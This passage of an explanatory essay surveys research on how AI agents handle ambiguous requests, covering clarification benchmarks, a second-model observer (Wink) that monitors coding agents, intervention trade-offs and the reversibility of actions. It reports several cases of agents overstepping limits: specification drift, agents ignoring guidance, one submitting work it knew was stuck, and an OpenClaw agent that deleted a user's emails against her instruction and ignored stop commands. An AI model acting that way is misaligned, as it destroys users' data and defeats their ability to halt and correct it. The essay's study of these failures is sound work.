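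Wen and colleagues sorted their deep research agents' responses into three groups. An agent asked if it put a question to the user, assumed if it pointed out the gap and continued on a stated assumption, and was unaware if nothing it wrote showed that it had recognised the gap. These are the results for the questions with all of the details removed, on three sets of test questions:

| Test questions and response | DR Tulu-8B | GPT-5.4 with search tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
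|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA, asked | 0.2% | 18.1% | 1.2% |
| ResearchQA, assumed | 12.6% | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| ResearchQA, unaware | 87.2% | 74.3% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench, asked | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| ScholarQA-Bench, assumed | 12.9% | 13.9% | 15.5% |
| ScholarQA-Bench, unaware | 86.1% | 73.1% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench, asked | 1.0% | 12.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench, assumed | 51.0% | 32.6% | 18.0% |
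| DeepResearch Bench, unaware | 48.0% | 54.7% | 80.0% |

A language model did the sorting and agreed closely with human labels on 192 responses. Without the details, the reports fit the original questions much less well, but their citations supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked the sources would find no sign that the agent had answered a different question.

Responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than unaware ones in three of the four kinds of altered question. Wen and colleagues think the agents may have recognised mainly the serious gaps and guessed at the mild ones, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The experiment also tests spotting a gap in a question more than reacting to evidence, because a question with its scope removed may give the agent nothing to find later. The Q1 agent, by contrast, has a dated report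 and a file header as evidence.

### A second model as observer

If an agent tends to follow its own momentum, another model could read over its shoulder. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a system that does this for the coding agents used by thousands of developers at Meta. It works like this:

1. The agent works as usual, and the harness records its trajectory.
2. Every few steps, the harness sends the trajectory so far to a second model, the observer. In one trial, the interval was five steps. The agent carries on without waiting for an answer.
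3. The observer looks for known kinds of misbehaviour. If it finds one, it returns the name, its reasoning and some guidance, mostly things to do and to avoid.
4. After each of the agent's actions, the harness checks whether an answer has arrived.
5. If the answer reports a problem, the harness adds the guidance to the agent's context as a system reminder, and the agent takes it into account when choosing its next action.

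In one session, a developer asked an agent to run a particular code-review tool in its thorough mode. The agent instead started collecting the changes and reading the code itself. After the observer flagged this, the agent ran the tool and finished the job.

Nanda and colleagues use "specification drift" to mean either not following the user's instructions or making changes nobody requested. Their classifiers found the first in 15.95% of nearly 43,000 trajectories sampled over five weeks, and the second in 6.62%. These figures include cases in which the agent ignored a clear instruction, so they aren't rates of misreading. Some detections are also false. The researchers required a precision of at least 80%, so up to one in five may be wrong. The rate of not following instructions varied by model, from 13.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 18.69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

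An observer may have more trouble with a plausible misreading than with a broken instruction, because it sees the same vague request as the agent. At step 10 of the Q1 task, it would see a request for Q1 and an agent working on January to March, which would seem to match. It could catch the misreading at step 4 if it questioned the July date, or at step 19 if it connected the header with the plan. Its one advantage over the agent would be that it hadn't chosen January itself.

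### What "recovered" means

Nanda and colleagues report that, of 1,627 trajectories with specification drift in which the observer stepped in once, 1,429 (87.83%) recovered. They used another language model to judge recovery from the trajectory up to the reminder, the reminder itself and the next 15 steps. An agent counted as recovered if the same misbehaviour didn't come back in those steps and the agent was clearly making progress.

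The definition doesn't require the agent to undo anything, and the study doesn't report how often agents reverted their earlier wrong changes. If the observer flags the fiscal year at step 19, and the agent switches to April to June and works steadily through step 34, it would count as recovered even if the three leads still had January-to-March figures in their inboxes and a dashboard table still held the wrong quarter. For a job that only reads files, stopping the mistaken behaviour may be enough. For the Q1 task, it is about half of the recovery, because the emailed figures and the table still need correcting.

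There are other reasons to read the 87.83% recovery rate cautiously. The researchers checked tens of the judge's verdicts by hand and put its precision at 85.71%, so about one in seven of its "recovered" labels was wrong. If that precision held for specification drift, about 1,225 of the 1,429 recoveries would be real. That is 75% of the 1,627 single-reminder trajectories, not counting any real recoveries the judge rejected. The figure also leaves out the 1,415 trajectories that needed more than one reminder, 78.52% of which recovered. An agent that doesn't respond to the first reminder is likely to get another, which moves it out of the single-reminder group and raises that group's recovery rate.

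The recovery rate also has no comparison group, and some agents would have corrected themselves without a reminder. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some reminders arrived after the agent had already recovered. A separate trial gives a better idea of the reminders' effect. The observer monitored live sessions, sending guidance in some and withholding it in others. It found misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks without guidance and 15.14% with it, a reduction of about a fifth. These figures cover every kind of misbehaviour, including loops and failed tool calls.

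The largest test ran for 15 days, with Wink switched on for half of live traffic and off for the other half. With Wink on, developers had to step in 4.2% less often per session, sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process), and the rate of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. These gains are modest but worthwhile across thousands of developers. The test didn't measure whether the finished work was closer to what the developers had wanted.

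Nanda and colleagues read a sample of the trajectories that hadn't recovered and found that the most common reason, in 37% of cases, was that the agent had ignored the guidance.

### False alarms and hidden corrections

An agent that doubts every reading is also a problem, because most readings are right. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict, partway through a task, whether an agent would fail. The predictor scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, these interventions cut one model's success rate from 64% to about 38%. The two other models' success rates fell little or not at all at their best settings.

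Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervening rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. Intervening changes the success rate by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, so it helps only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on the household simulation, interventions rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the agent was failing about 89% of the time, so intervening helped a little. If an agent misreads one request in six, a warning that rescues half of the misreadings must spoil fewer than one in ten of the other tasks to raise the success rate.

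Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer and abandoned it after being interrupted. Yet the Q1 agent had most to gain from a warning at step 4, when it hadn't changed anything. The interventions in the study undid a step or warned of likely failure, without telling the agent what to check. Comparing last year's report with the monthly tables takes an action or two and, if the reading is right, leaves the plan unchanged. Checks like this should spoil far fewer tasks, although the study didn't test them, or any coding tasks. More specific warnings aren't automatically safer. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written for the situation, one model did better and another did much worse.

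Wink doesn't show the user the reminder. This spares developers a stream of alerts, many about problems the agent can fix by itself, but it also means that the user, who knows what the request meant, can't correct the observer. If the live observer only just meets the researchers' 80% accuracy bar, up to one reminder in five goes to an agent that was doing what the user wanted.

The Q1 task could go wrong this way even after the agent notices its mistake. Suppose the agent reads the header at step 19 and turns to the April figures. The observer has seen 18 steps of January-to-March work, so it mistakes the switch for drift, and the agent gets a reminder to return to the original task. The user could easily have said which months they meant, but they would see only that the agent opened the April table and then went back to January.

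## Deciding whether to stop, ask or carry on

At step 19, the file header and the date on last year's report suggest to the Q1 agent that Q1 means April to June, but a planning sheet from the sales team uses calendar quarters. About 21 steps remain. The agent should decide whether to stop, ask or carry on before it takes step 20, because each further step on the wrong quarter leaves more to correct.

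### What the agent can do

Halting at once is right when the agent's current action is doing the damage, for example if it is emailing the wrong figures to a long list of people one by one. But halting can do harm in the middle of a change that only makes sense when complete. If the agent stops a script that has replaced only half the rows of a dashboard table, the table will mix data from two quarters and its totals will match neither.

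In that situation the agent would do better to end the current step safely and then ask. It could let the script finish, so that the table is at least consistent, or restore the old rows if it has a copy.

The agent can also ask and keep working while it waits, as long as it sticks to work that both readings share. The report needs the same layout and list of regions whichever quarter the user meant. The agent can also check which of its 18 actions used the January-to-March dates, since that only involves reading. In some harnesses, though, a question ends the agent's turn, and it can't continue until the user replies.

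If the doubt is small, the agent can carry on and state its assumption, for example "I'm taking Q1 to mean January to March." This takes the user almost no effort to read, but it protects them only if they read it before the figures reach anyone else.

The agent can also describe the current state of the task and hand the rest back to the user. This makes sense when all the remaining work depends on an answer the agent won't get, or when the next step needs access it doesn't have.

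An agent can combine several of these options. At step 19, it could leave the dashboard and the email alone, send a question, and continue with the layout.

### Reasons to ask and reasons to press on

The user can say in a few seconds which quarter they meant, and the agent can't find this out by searching if only the user knows it. The agent's own guess is often a poor substitute for the user's answer, as the wrong-target rates in Ji and colleagues' experiment showed. Mistakes also spread to later steps, where each copy must be fixed separately.

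Vague wording such as "Q1" may be especially dangerous because it doesn't look like missing information. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing benchmarks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. They found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could make a task harder for an agent than deleting it. The agent tended to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas an omission might have prompted it to ask.

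However, Pu and colleagues name three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the user, the task may stall until the answer comes, and too many questions reduce the user's trust. They didn't measure any of these, but all three are plausible. People hand over a 40-step job so they can think about something else. If the user is in a meeting, the agent could wait for hours with a half-updated dashboard on display. Some questions are also unnecessary because the answer is in a file the agent hasn't opened yet.

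Agents do respond to how busy they think the user is. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 100 incomplete tasks, three times each, with different notes about the user:

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked in 300 runs | Gain in average score from being able to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
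| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The score gives partial credit for finishing parts of a task. Increasing the number of questions from 186 to 241 raised the score by half a point, which was probably not worth 55 more interruptions. Reducing it from 186 to 124 lowered the score by more than six points. So a note about a busy user prevented some useful questions as well as some pointless ones.

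### When a question pays for itself

Whether the agent should ask depends on how likely its current reading is to be wrong, how much time and effort a question would take, and how much extra work or harm would result from finishing on the wrong reading instead of correcting it now. The work of fixing the steps already taken doesn't affect the decision, because someone has to do it whether the mistake is corrected now or later.

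Asking incurs a loss of *c*. Carrying on has an expected loss of *pL*, where *p* is the probability that the agent has misread the instruction and *L* is the loss if it has. Asking therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

Suppose a question takes 2 minutes of the Q1 user's time, and finishing on the wrong quarter would take 30 minutes more of it than correcting now. The agent should then ask if the chance of a misreading is above 2/30, or about 7%. If the chance is 60%, the user would lose an expected 18 minutes if the agent carried on, so it should clearly ask. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so the agent should carry on, preferably stating its assumption. That is only half a minute less than a question would take, so the wrong choice would hardly matter in this case.

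If there is a 60% chance that the first reading is wrong, switching to April to June without asking still leaves a 40% chance of error. If that error would waste as much time as the first, the expected loss is 12 minutes, much more than asking would take. If the evidence had put the chance at 95%, the expected loss from switching would be only 1.5 minutes. With two readings and these times, asking saves time on average when the chance that the first reading is wrong is between about 7% and 93%. Opening another file takes none of the user's time and may move the chance out of that range, so the agent should normally do that before it asks.

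An irreversible step greatly lowers the threshold for asking. Suppose step 20 would refresh a page that automatically orders stock based on the quarter's sales, and the supplier doesn't accept cancellations. If the agent has the wrong quarter, the firm is stuck with the wrong stock, which the user would consider as bad as losing another 270 minutes. *L* is now 300 minutes, and the threshold falls to 2/300, about 0.7%. The 5% doubt that didn't justify a question before now does, because the expected loss is 15 minutes.

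It makes more sense to apply the test to each action than to the task as a whole. An agent with a 5% doubt can hold back the page that orders stock and carry on with the other steps, for which the threshold is still about 7%.

Waiting for a reply can instead raise the threshold. If the user takes three hours to reply and a half-updated dashboard wastes five minutes of other people's time every hour, asking uses up 17 minutes instead of 2, and the threshold rises to 57%. The best response is usually to make the dashboard consistent before asking, which brings the total back down to about 2 minutes.

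A question may also fail to get the information the agent needs. If questions work only half the time, asking saves half as much on average and the threshold doubles to about 13%.

The weak point is that the agent has to estimate *p* itself, and an agent that has misread a request tends to think its reading is correct. If it puts its doubt at 5% when it should be 20%, it can do the arithmetic correctly and still make the wrong choice.

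Training a model to estimate the benefit of a question directly might help. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by stopping an agent partway through a task and running several continuations, some in which it asks a particular question and some in which it chooses its own next step. The difference in average results is the value of that question at that point. A small second model learns to predict this value, and the finished system asks only when the prediction is above zero. In one example, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about them but couldn't change the choice, whereas asking when they need to arrive could settle it.

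With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this method had the best average score in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tried. In a travel-planning test it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. However, the users were simulated, and the method needs many continuations from the same moment, which a real person can't provide. A threshold of zero makes sense only if the score accounts for the burden on the user. If a benchmark doesn't penalize questions, the system will ask one for even a tiny improvement.

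### How much a late answer is worth

*L* depends on when the answer arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) were the first to measure by how much, in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 of the incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' set. Their introductory example is nearly the same as the Q1 task, with an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters.

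The tasks come from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has 36 short jobs that involve calling outside tools, TheAgentCompany has 30 office jobs in a simulated firm, and SWE-Bench Pro has 18 repairs to real code. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions. In one it had the complete request, and in another it had an incomplete request and no help. In the other five, it started with the incomplete request and received a message with the missing detail 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." Gulati and colleagues calculated these percentages from the average number of actions the same model took on the complete version. They used four models on MCP-Atlas and three on each of the other two benchmarks, for a total of 6,048 runs.

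The researchers supplied the answer themselves, so the results show only how much it helped at each point in the task, not whether the agent would have noticed the gap or asked a good question.

Gulati and colleagues start from a bound on that value:

`VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) × (1 − C_d(t))`

*d* is the kind of information that is missing, and VOI, the value of information, is how much better the task goes if the agent learns it at time *t*. *C* is commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. An answer can never be worth more than it was at the start, and it loses value in proportion to this share. In the Q1 task, nine of the first 18 actions used the wrong dates in something the agent wrote or sent (six file edits, two tables and an email). By this measure, the answer has lost half its value by step 19.

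The bound is more useful as a rough guide than as a formula. Taken literally, if an agent's first action depends on the missing detail, *C* is already 1 and an answer at step 2 is worthless, even with 38 steps to go. It makes more sense to measure commitment against the whole task, so that nine committed actions out of 40 would leave up to 78% of the value. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo committed actions, but Git can restore six of those nine. And it gives the email to the regional leads the same weight as a file edit. Gulati and colleagues never measured *C*. They used the bound to predict that answers about missing goals would be needed early, while answers about missing inputs, such as which file to use, would lose value more gradually.

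These are the main results. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, where a case is one model on one task:

| Missing information and benchmark | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
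| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, telling the agent the goal 10% of the way through a task was nearly as good as telling it at the start, but by 70% telling it no longer helped. Those tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. The result supports settling the goal before doing much, but it is weaker evidence that agents should ask in the first tenth of a long job. In the 40-step Q1 task, 10% would be step 4, before the agent had changed anything.

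On code repair, late corrections still helped. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through the task succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. Code is easy to rewrite, and a test will usually show whether the rewrite worked. The gap may be somewhat overstated because a few of these tasks took a single action, so the "90%" message arrived at the same time as the "10%" one. The groups that never got the detail could also include up to four extra cases, but even if all four failed, removing them would raise the 46% only to about 55%.

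Gulati and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that putting off any kind of clarification past the middle of a task leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, every kind of late answer beat no answer. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about goals made no difference. The clearest case of harm was for answers about inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 0.25 when the answer came 90% of the way through the task and 0.33 with no answer, a difference of about two cases out of 28. Elsewhere in the paper, they conclude that the benefit of clarification shrinks gradually, with no sharp cutoff.

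Late answers did waste work. On TheAgentCompany, a fully informed agent would have skipped none of the actions taken before a message at 10%, but 21.7% of those taken before a message at 90%. Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits, because an action can teach the agent something even if a fully informed agent wouldn't have needed it.

The study applies less to the Q1 task than its opening example suggests. Its message templates treat a time period as a constraint, and the constraint tasks on MCP-Atlas were so hard that the success rate was only 12%, whether the request was complete or incomplete. The SWE-Bench Pro results for constraints are more encouraging, but they come from code repair. At most, they suggest that an answer at step 19 is probably still worth having, especially for the parts of the job that the agent can redo with little work.

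### How agents use the chance to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on office tasks in which the agent could decide for itself whether and when to ask a question. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These results overstate how readily the models ask unprompted, because the researchers told them that the task might be missing critical information and that they should use the question tool to get it.

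GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in fewer of its sessions (3% versus 11%). The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking questions lowered GPT-5.2's success rate.

Agents can't always follow the advice to settle things early, because many gaps aren't visible then. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, most of which an agent would discover only by working on the task. For example, a question about "quick pit stops" in a racing database might leave out how many seconds counts as quick. The agent can ask a simulated person, who answers only questions aimed at one of the gaps.

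On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when Trinh and colleagues gave it only the task description. So an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of what it needs to know. It can first explore without changing anything, as the Q1 agent did at step 4, and ask about whatever it finds before it starts to write.

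The agents did badly even when they could explore and ask questions. The four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they were given the missing details at the start, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for them. On the coding tasks, the range fell from 67%–85% to 1%–9%. The test is harsh, since an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass. But the models often didn't ask, and when they did, only between a quarter and just over half of their questions were about a real gap. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

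How often an agent asks for clarification depends on its harness as well as its model. *AM-Bench* ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, using both complete requests and requests with ambiguous or missing goals, context or constraints, for 20,160 runs in total. Agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked for clarification in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete requests. The same models asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of these runs in the other three harnesses.

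Nobody replied to these requests, so the researchers estimated how much a reply would have helped by substituting the same model and harness's results on the complete request. When the goal was missing, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%. When a constraint was missing, it raised the rate only from zero to 3.2%. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with a missing constraint, but nearly always violated that constraint. The estimates are probably too high, because they assume that an agent that gets an answer partway through does as well as one that had it from the start.

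Clarifying questions can't do much about rules the agent doesn't know exist, so a user who cares about a rule like "don't email anyone outside the company" has to state it.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both address this choice in their published documents on how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists misunderstanding the task as one way an assistant can pursue the wrong objective. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI tells its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

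In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects models doing agentic work to fill in missing details themselves rather than ask about everything, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. An earlier version of the Spec had a rule about stating assumptions and asking when appropriate. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists this rule among the guidelines, which are defaults that a user or developer can change.

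In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic notes that waiting for a person during a long task can take a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this delay, such as finding a way to ask its question and working productively in the meantime, or making its choices clear and reversible. It also wants Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, and suggests that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one of them.

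Both companies advise agents to fill small gaps themselves but to have a much lower threshold for asking before doing something irreversible. This agrees with the calculation above, though neither company gives a numerical threshold. The test results suggest that models from both companies still fall well short of this advice.

### When the user says stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described giving an OpenClaw agent access to her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one it began deleting messages. Stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, so she had to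 run to the computer that hosted the agent and kill its processes.

Accounts differ on how much damage the agent did. TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete them. The story also rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots.

According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to fit the context. She believes the instruction to wait was lost in the process. If so, the agent had no reason to weigh asking against carrying on, because its context no longer contained that instruction. It neither misread the instruction nor decided to take a risk.

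Compaction wouldn't explain why the later stop messages failed. That can happen because the harness holds new messages until a run of tool calls has finished, or because the model reads them and carries on. Either way, a stop command that depends on the model reading and obeying a message isn't reliable enough. The harness should have a control that cuts off tool calls directly, and users need to be able to reach it from wherever they instruct the agent. A rule like Yue's also belongs in the harness, as a permission check on deletions, which would have survived compaction.

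When a user says stop, the agent should stop without weighing whether to carry on. Stopping doesn't interrupt the user, who has already stepped in and may know something the agent doesn't. The only reason to delay is a half-finished change, which doesn't apply to deleting emails because each deletion is complete in itself. If the Q1 user wrote "stop" while a script was halfway through a table, the agent should pause the script, tell the user that the table now mixes two quarters, and let them choose whether to finish the update or undo it.

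According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent afterwards admitted violating the instruction and promised not to do it again. Such a promise is unreliable if the next compaction can remove it too.

### Writing the question

A question in the middle of a task has to make sense to someone who has been thinking about something else. For the Q1 agent at step 19, it could look like this:

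> Does "Q1" in your request mean January to March or April to June? I've been using January to March, which matches the calendar quarters in the sales team's planning sheet, but a header in the sales data says the fiscal year starts on 1 April, and last year's Q1 report is dated 8 July. The draft report, two dashboard tables and an email I sent to the three regional leads all use January to March. I've stopped sending email and changing the dashboard, and I'm working on the layout, which is the same either way. If you haven't replied when I finish it, I'll draft an April-to-June version on a separate branch and leave everything else alone.

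The choice comes first, so the user can answer in three words without reading further. A vaguer question, such as "Could you clarify the reporting period?", might get the reply "Q1", which leaves it unclear whether the user means the fiscal or the calendar quarter. In Gulati and colleagues' sessions, GPT-5.2 asked "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?", which is close to ideal.

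The evidence lets the user check the agent's reasoning. The user may know that the header is out of date, or that both readings are wrong because they wanted last year's figures for comparison. The agent should also give the evidence against its new theory, so that it doesn't steer the user towards the answer it expects.

The user can judge how urgent the question is from the list of items that already contain January-to-March figures. Without it, they might leave a question about dates until the evening rather than phone the leads straight away.

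When the agent asks a question, it also tells the user what it has put on hold and what it will do if they don't answer. This default has to be something the user can discard without consequences. A new draft on a separate branch would work, but a second email to the leads would not. Without a default, the agent either waits indefinitely or eventually picks an interpretation itself, and the user doesn't know which to expect.

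The message asks about one thing. In Pu and colleagues' study, the most common fault in agents' questions was combining several into one, which makes it easy for the user to answer one part and overlook the rest. If the chart colours are also unspecified, the agent can pick some and mention them at the end. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) similarly argue in *ClarEval* that an agent with one precise question is more useful than one with ten vague ones. They score agents partly on how many conversation turns it takes to get each missing detail. The best of the eleven agents they tested needed about 1.5 turns on average, and another needed 2.4.

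## Which actions can be undone, and what must be saved beforehand

While the Q1 agent waits for an answer, it can work out which of its 18 actions it could take back.

### What the agent believes and what it has changed

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) splits an agent's state into two layers. The epistemic state is everything the agent has read, concluded and planned. It exists only as text in the context, so the harness can always cut it back to an earlier point. The other layer is the world state, which the agent can restore only in part. Cutting the context back to step 3 would remove the Q1 agent's notes about January, but the three leads would still have its email.

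Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world state:

| Class | Meaning | Plain example | The Q1 agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo | Reading a file | Nine read-only actions |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it | Six file edits on a Git branch and the overwrite of the table with a saved copy |
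| Compensable | It has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable | Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee | The email to the three leads |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or the remedy costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data | The overwrite of the table with no saved copy |

The name "idempotent" is slightly misleading. It normally describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated, and Zhai and colleagues formally define it that way. Overwriting a table twice with the same figures would meet that definition, even though the first overwrite destroys the old contents. Their plain description of idempotent actions as ones that don't change the world state is the safer guide.

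The last row of the table is provisional because the agent may be able to rebuild the lost table from the monthly sales data, which would make the overwrite compensable. Until it has checked, the agent should assume that it can't rebuild the table.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

`ρ(T) = idempotent and reversible tools / all tools available for the task`

If an agent can read files, create files, send email and make payments, two of its four tools are always idempotent or reversible, a ratio of 0.5. Suppose the Q1 agent can search files, read files, query tables, edit files on the branch, overwrite tables and send email. The first four are always idempotent or reversible, so its ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the harness saved every table before the agent overwrote it, overwriting would also be reversible, and the ratio would rise to 5/6, or about 0.83.

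The ratio is based on the agent's tools rather than the actions it takes. Zhai and colleagues infer that a task with *n* actions should include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* that are compensable or irreversible. For the 18 actions in the Q1 task, that would be at least six, but the agent took only two, and the other 16 (89%) were idempotent or reversible. The inference works if an agent uses all its tools about equally often, but most agents read far more than they send. The ratio also doesn't account for the stakes, since an email to three colleagues counts the same as one to 30,000 customers.

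Zhai and colleagues' own experiment only partly supports the ratio. They simulated three jobs (planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report) and changed the request partway through, usually so that it contradicted something the agent had just sent or booked. They compared agents that undid the conflicting work with agents that had known about the change from the start, scoring the results from 1 to 5. The gap was 0.19 points when every tool was idempotent or reversible (a ratio of 1), and 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 at ratios of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. (Their discussion gives the last gap as 0.87, which doesn't match their scores.) Recovery was harder once the agent had any tool that was neither idempotent nor reversible, but it didn't get steadily harder as the share of such tools grew.

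If an agent takes an action that conflicts with what the user meant and has no exact inverse, every recovery method has to deal with the consequences. If the action can't be undone at all, no method can give the user everything they asked for. A better model can't unsend an email, but a different tool or order of work might have prevented the problem.

### Why the tool alone doesn't settle it

Many coding agents do much of their work through one tool that runs shell commands, and a shell command can list a folder or erase it. No single class fits a tool like that. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, instead let the class of a call depend on its arguments and on what the harness has saved. Their scheme has five levels:

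| Level | Test | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
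| R4, irreversible | The call reveals information or destroys something for good | Never act alone |

R1 requires that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent can write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The Q1 table with a saved copy meets the first two conditions. It fails the third if a customer has already placed an order based on the dashboard, because restoring the table doesn't cancel the order.

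The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders at R4 because the recipients can't unread it. They admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance, and the three leads, who are the user's colleagues, could fall on either side of it. R4 is a sensible label before the agent sends an email, but "compensable" is more useful afterward because a quick correction limits the harm.

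An action's arguments can also change its level in ways that are easy to miss. A database command that begins with SELECT looks like a read but can call a function that changes data. During a review of the ratings, an AI assistant proposed R0 for a browser search tool and missed an option that writes the results to a file.

Saved state matters just as much. In this scheme, an overwrite can count as R1 if the agent's operator declares what the system saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts. The system must also confirm that the copy exists before the overwrite. If the save fails, the call returns to its original level. So the Q1 agent's two overwrites could be at opposite ends of the scale, even though it used the same tool for both.

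Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and put 62.1% at R0 and 21.5% at R4, with few in between. MCP lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no mark for an action that someone can compensate for. The levels Waghmare and Sufi derived from the existing marks differed from their own ratings for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

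In the file tests, putting back a saved copy undid the agent's edit when nobody had changed the file since. When someone had edited another paragraph in the meantime, putting back the copy erased that person's work in all four trials. A merge that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

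The other tests used Git, a small database system called SQLite, and three browsers:

| What happened | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A tool made an ordinary Git commit | Soft reset, which removes the last commit but keeps the files | Everything measured came back |
| A tool committed in the middle of merging two branches | The same | The files came back, but Git lost its record that a merge was under way |
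| A tool committed, then a colleague committed | The same | The colleague's commit disappeared from the branch and the tool's commit stayed |
| A tool created a SQLite table, then someone added a row | Delete the table | The database looked as it had at the start, but the new row was gone |
| A tool changed a SQLite row | The database's rollback command | Nothing happened, because the change was already final |
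| A tool changed a SQLite row after the test system saved the old value | Write the old value back if nobody has changed the row since | The old value came back |
| A tool closed a tab with unsaved text in a plain text box | Reopen the closed tab | The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari |
| A tool closed a tab with unsaved text in a rich text editor | Reopen the closed tab | The editor was empty in all three browsers |

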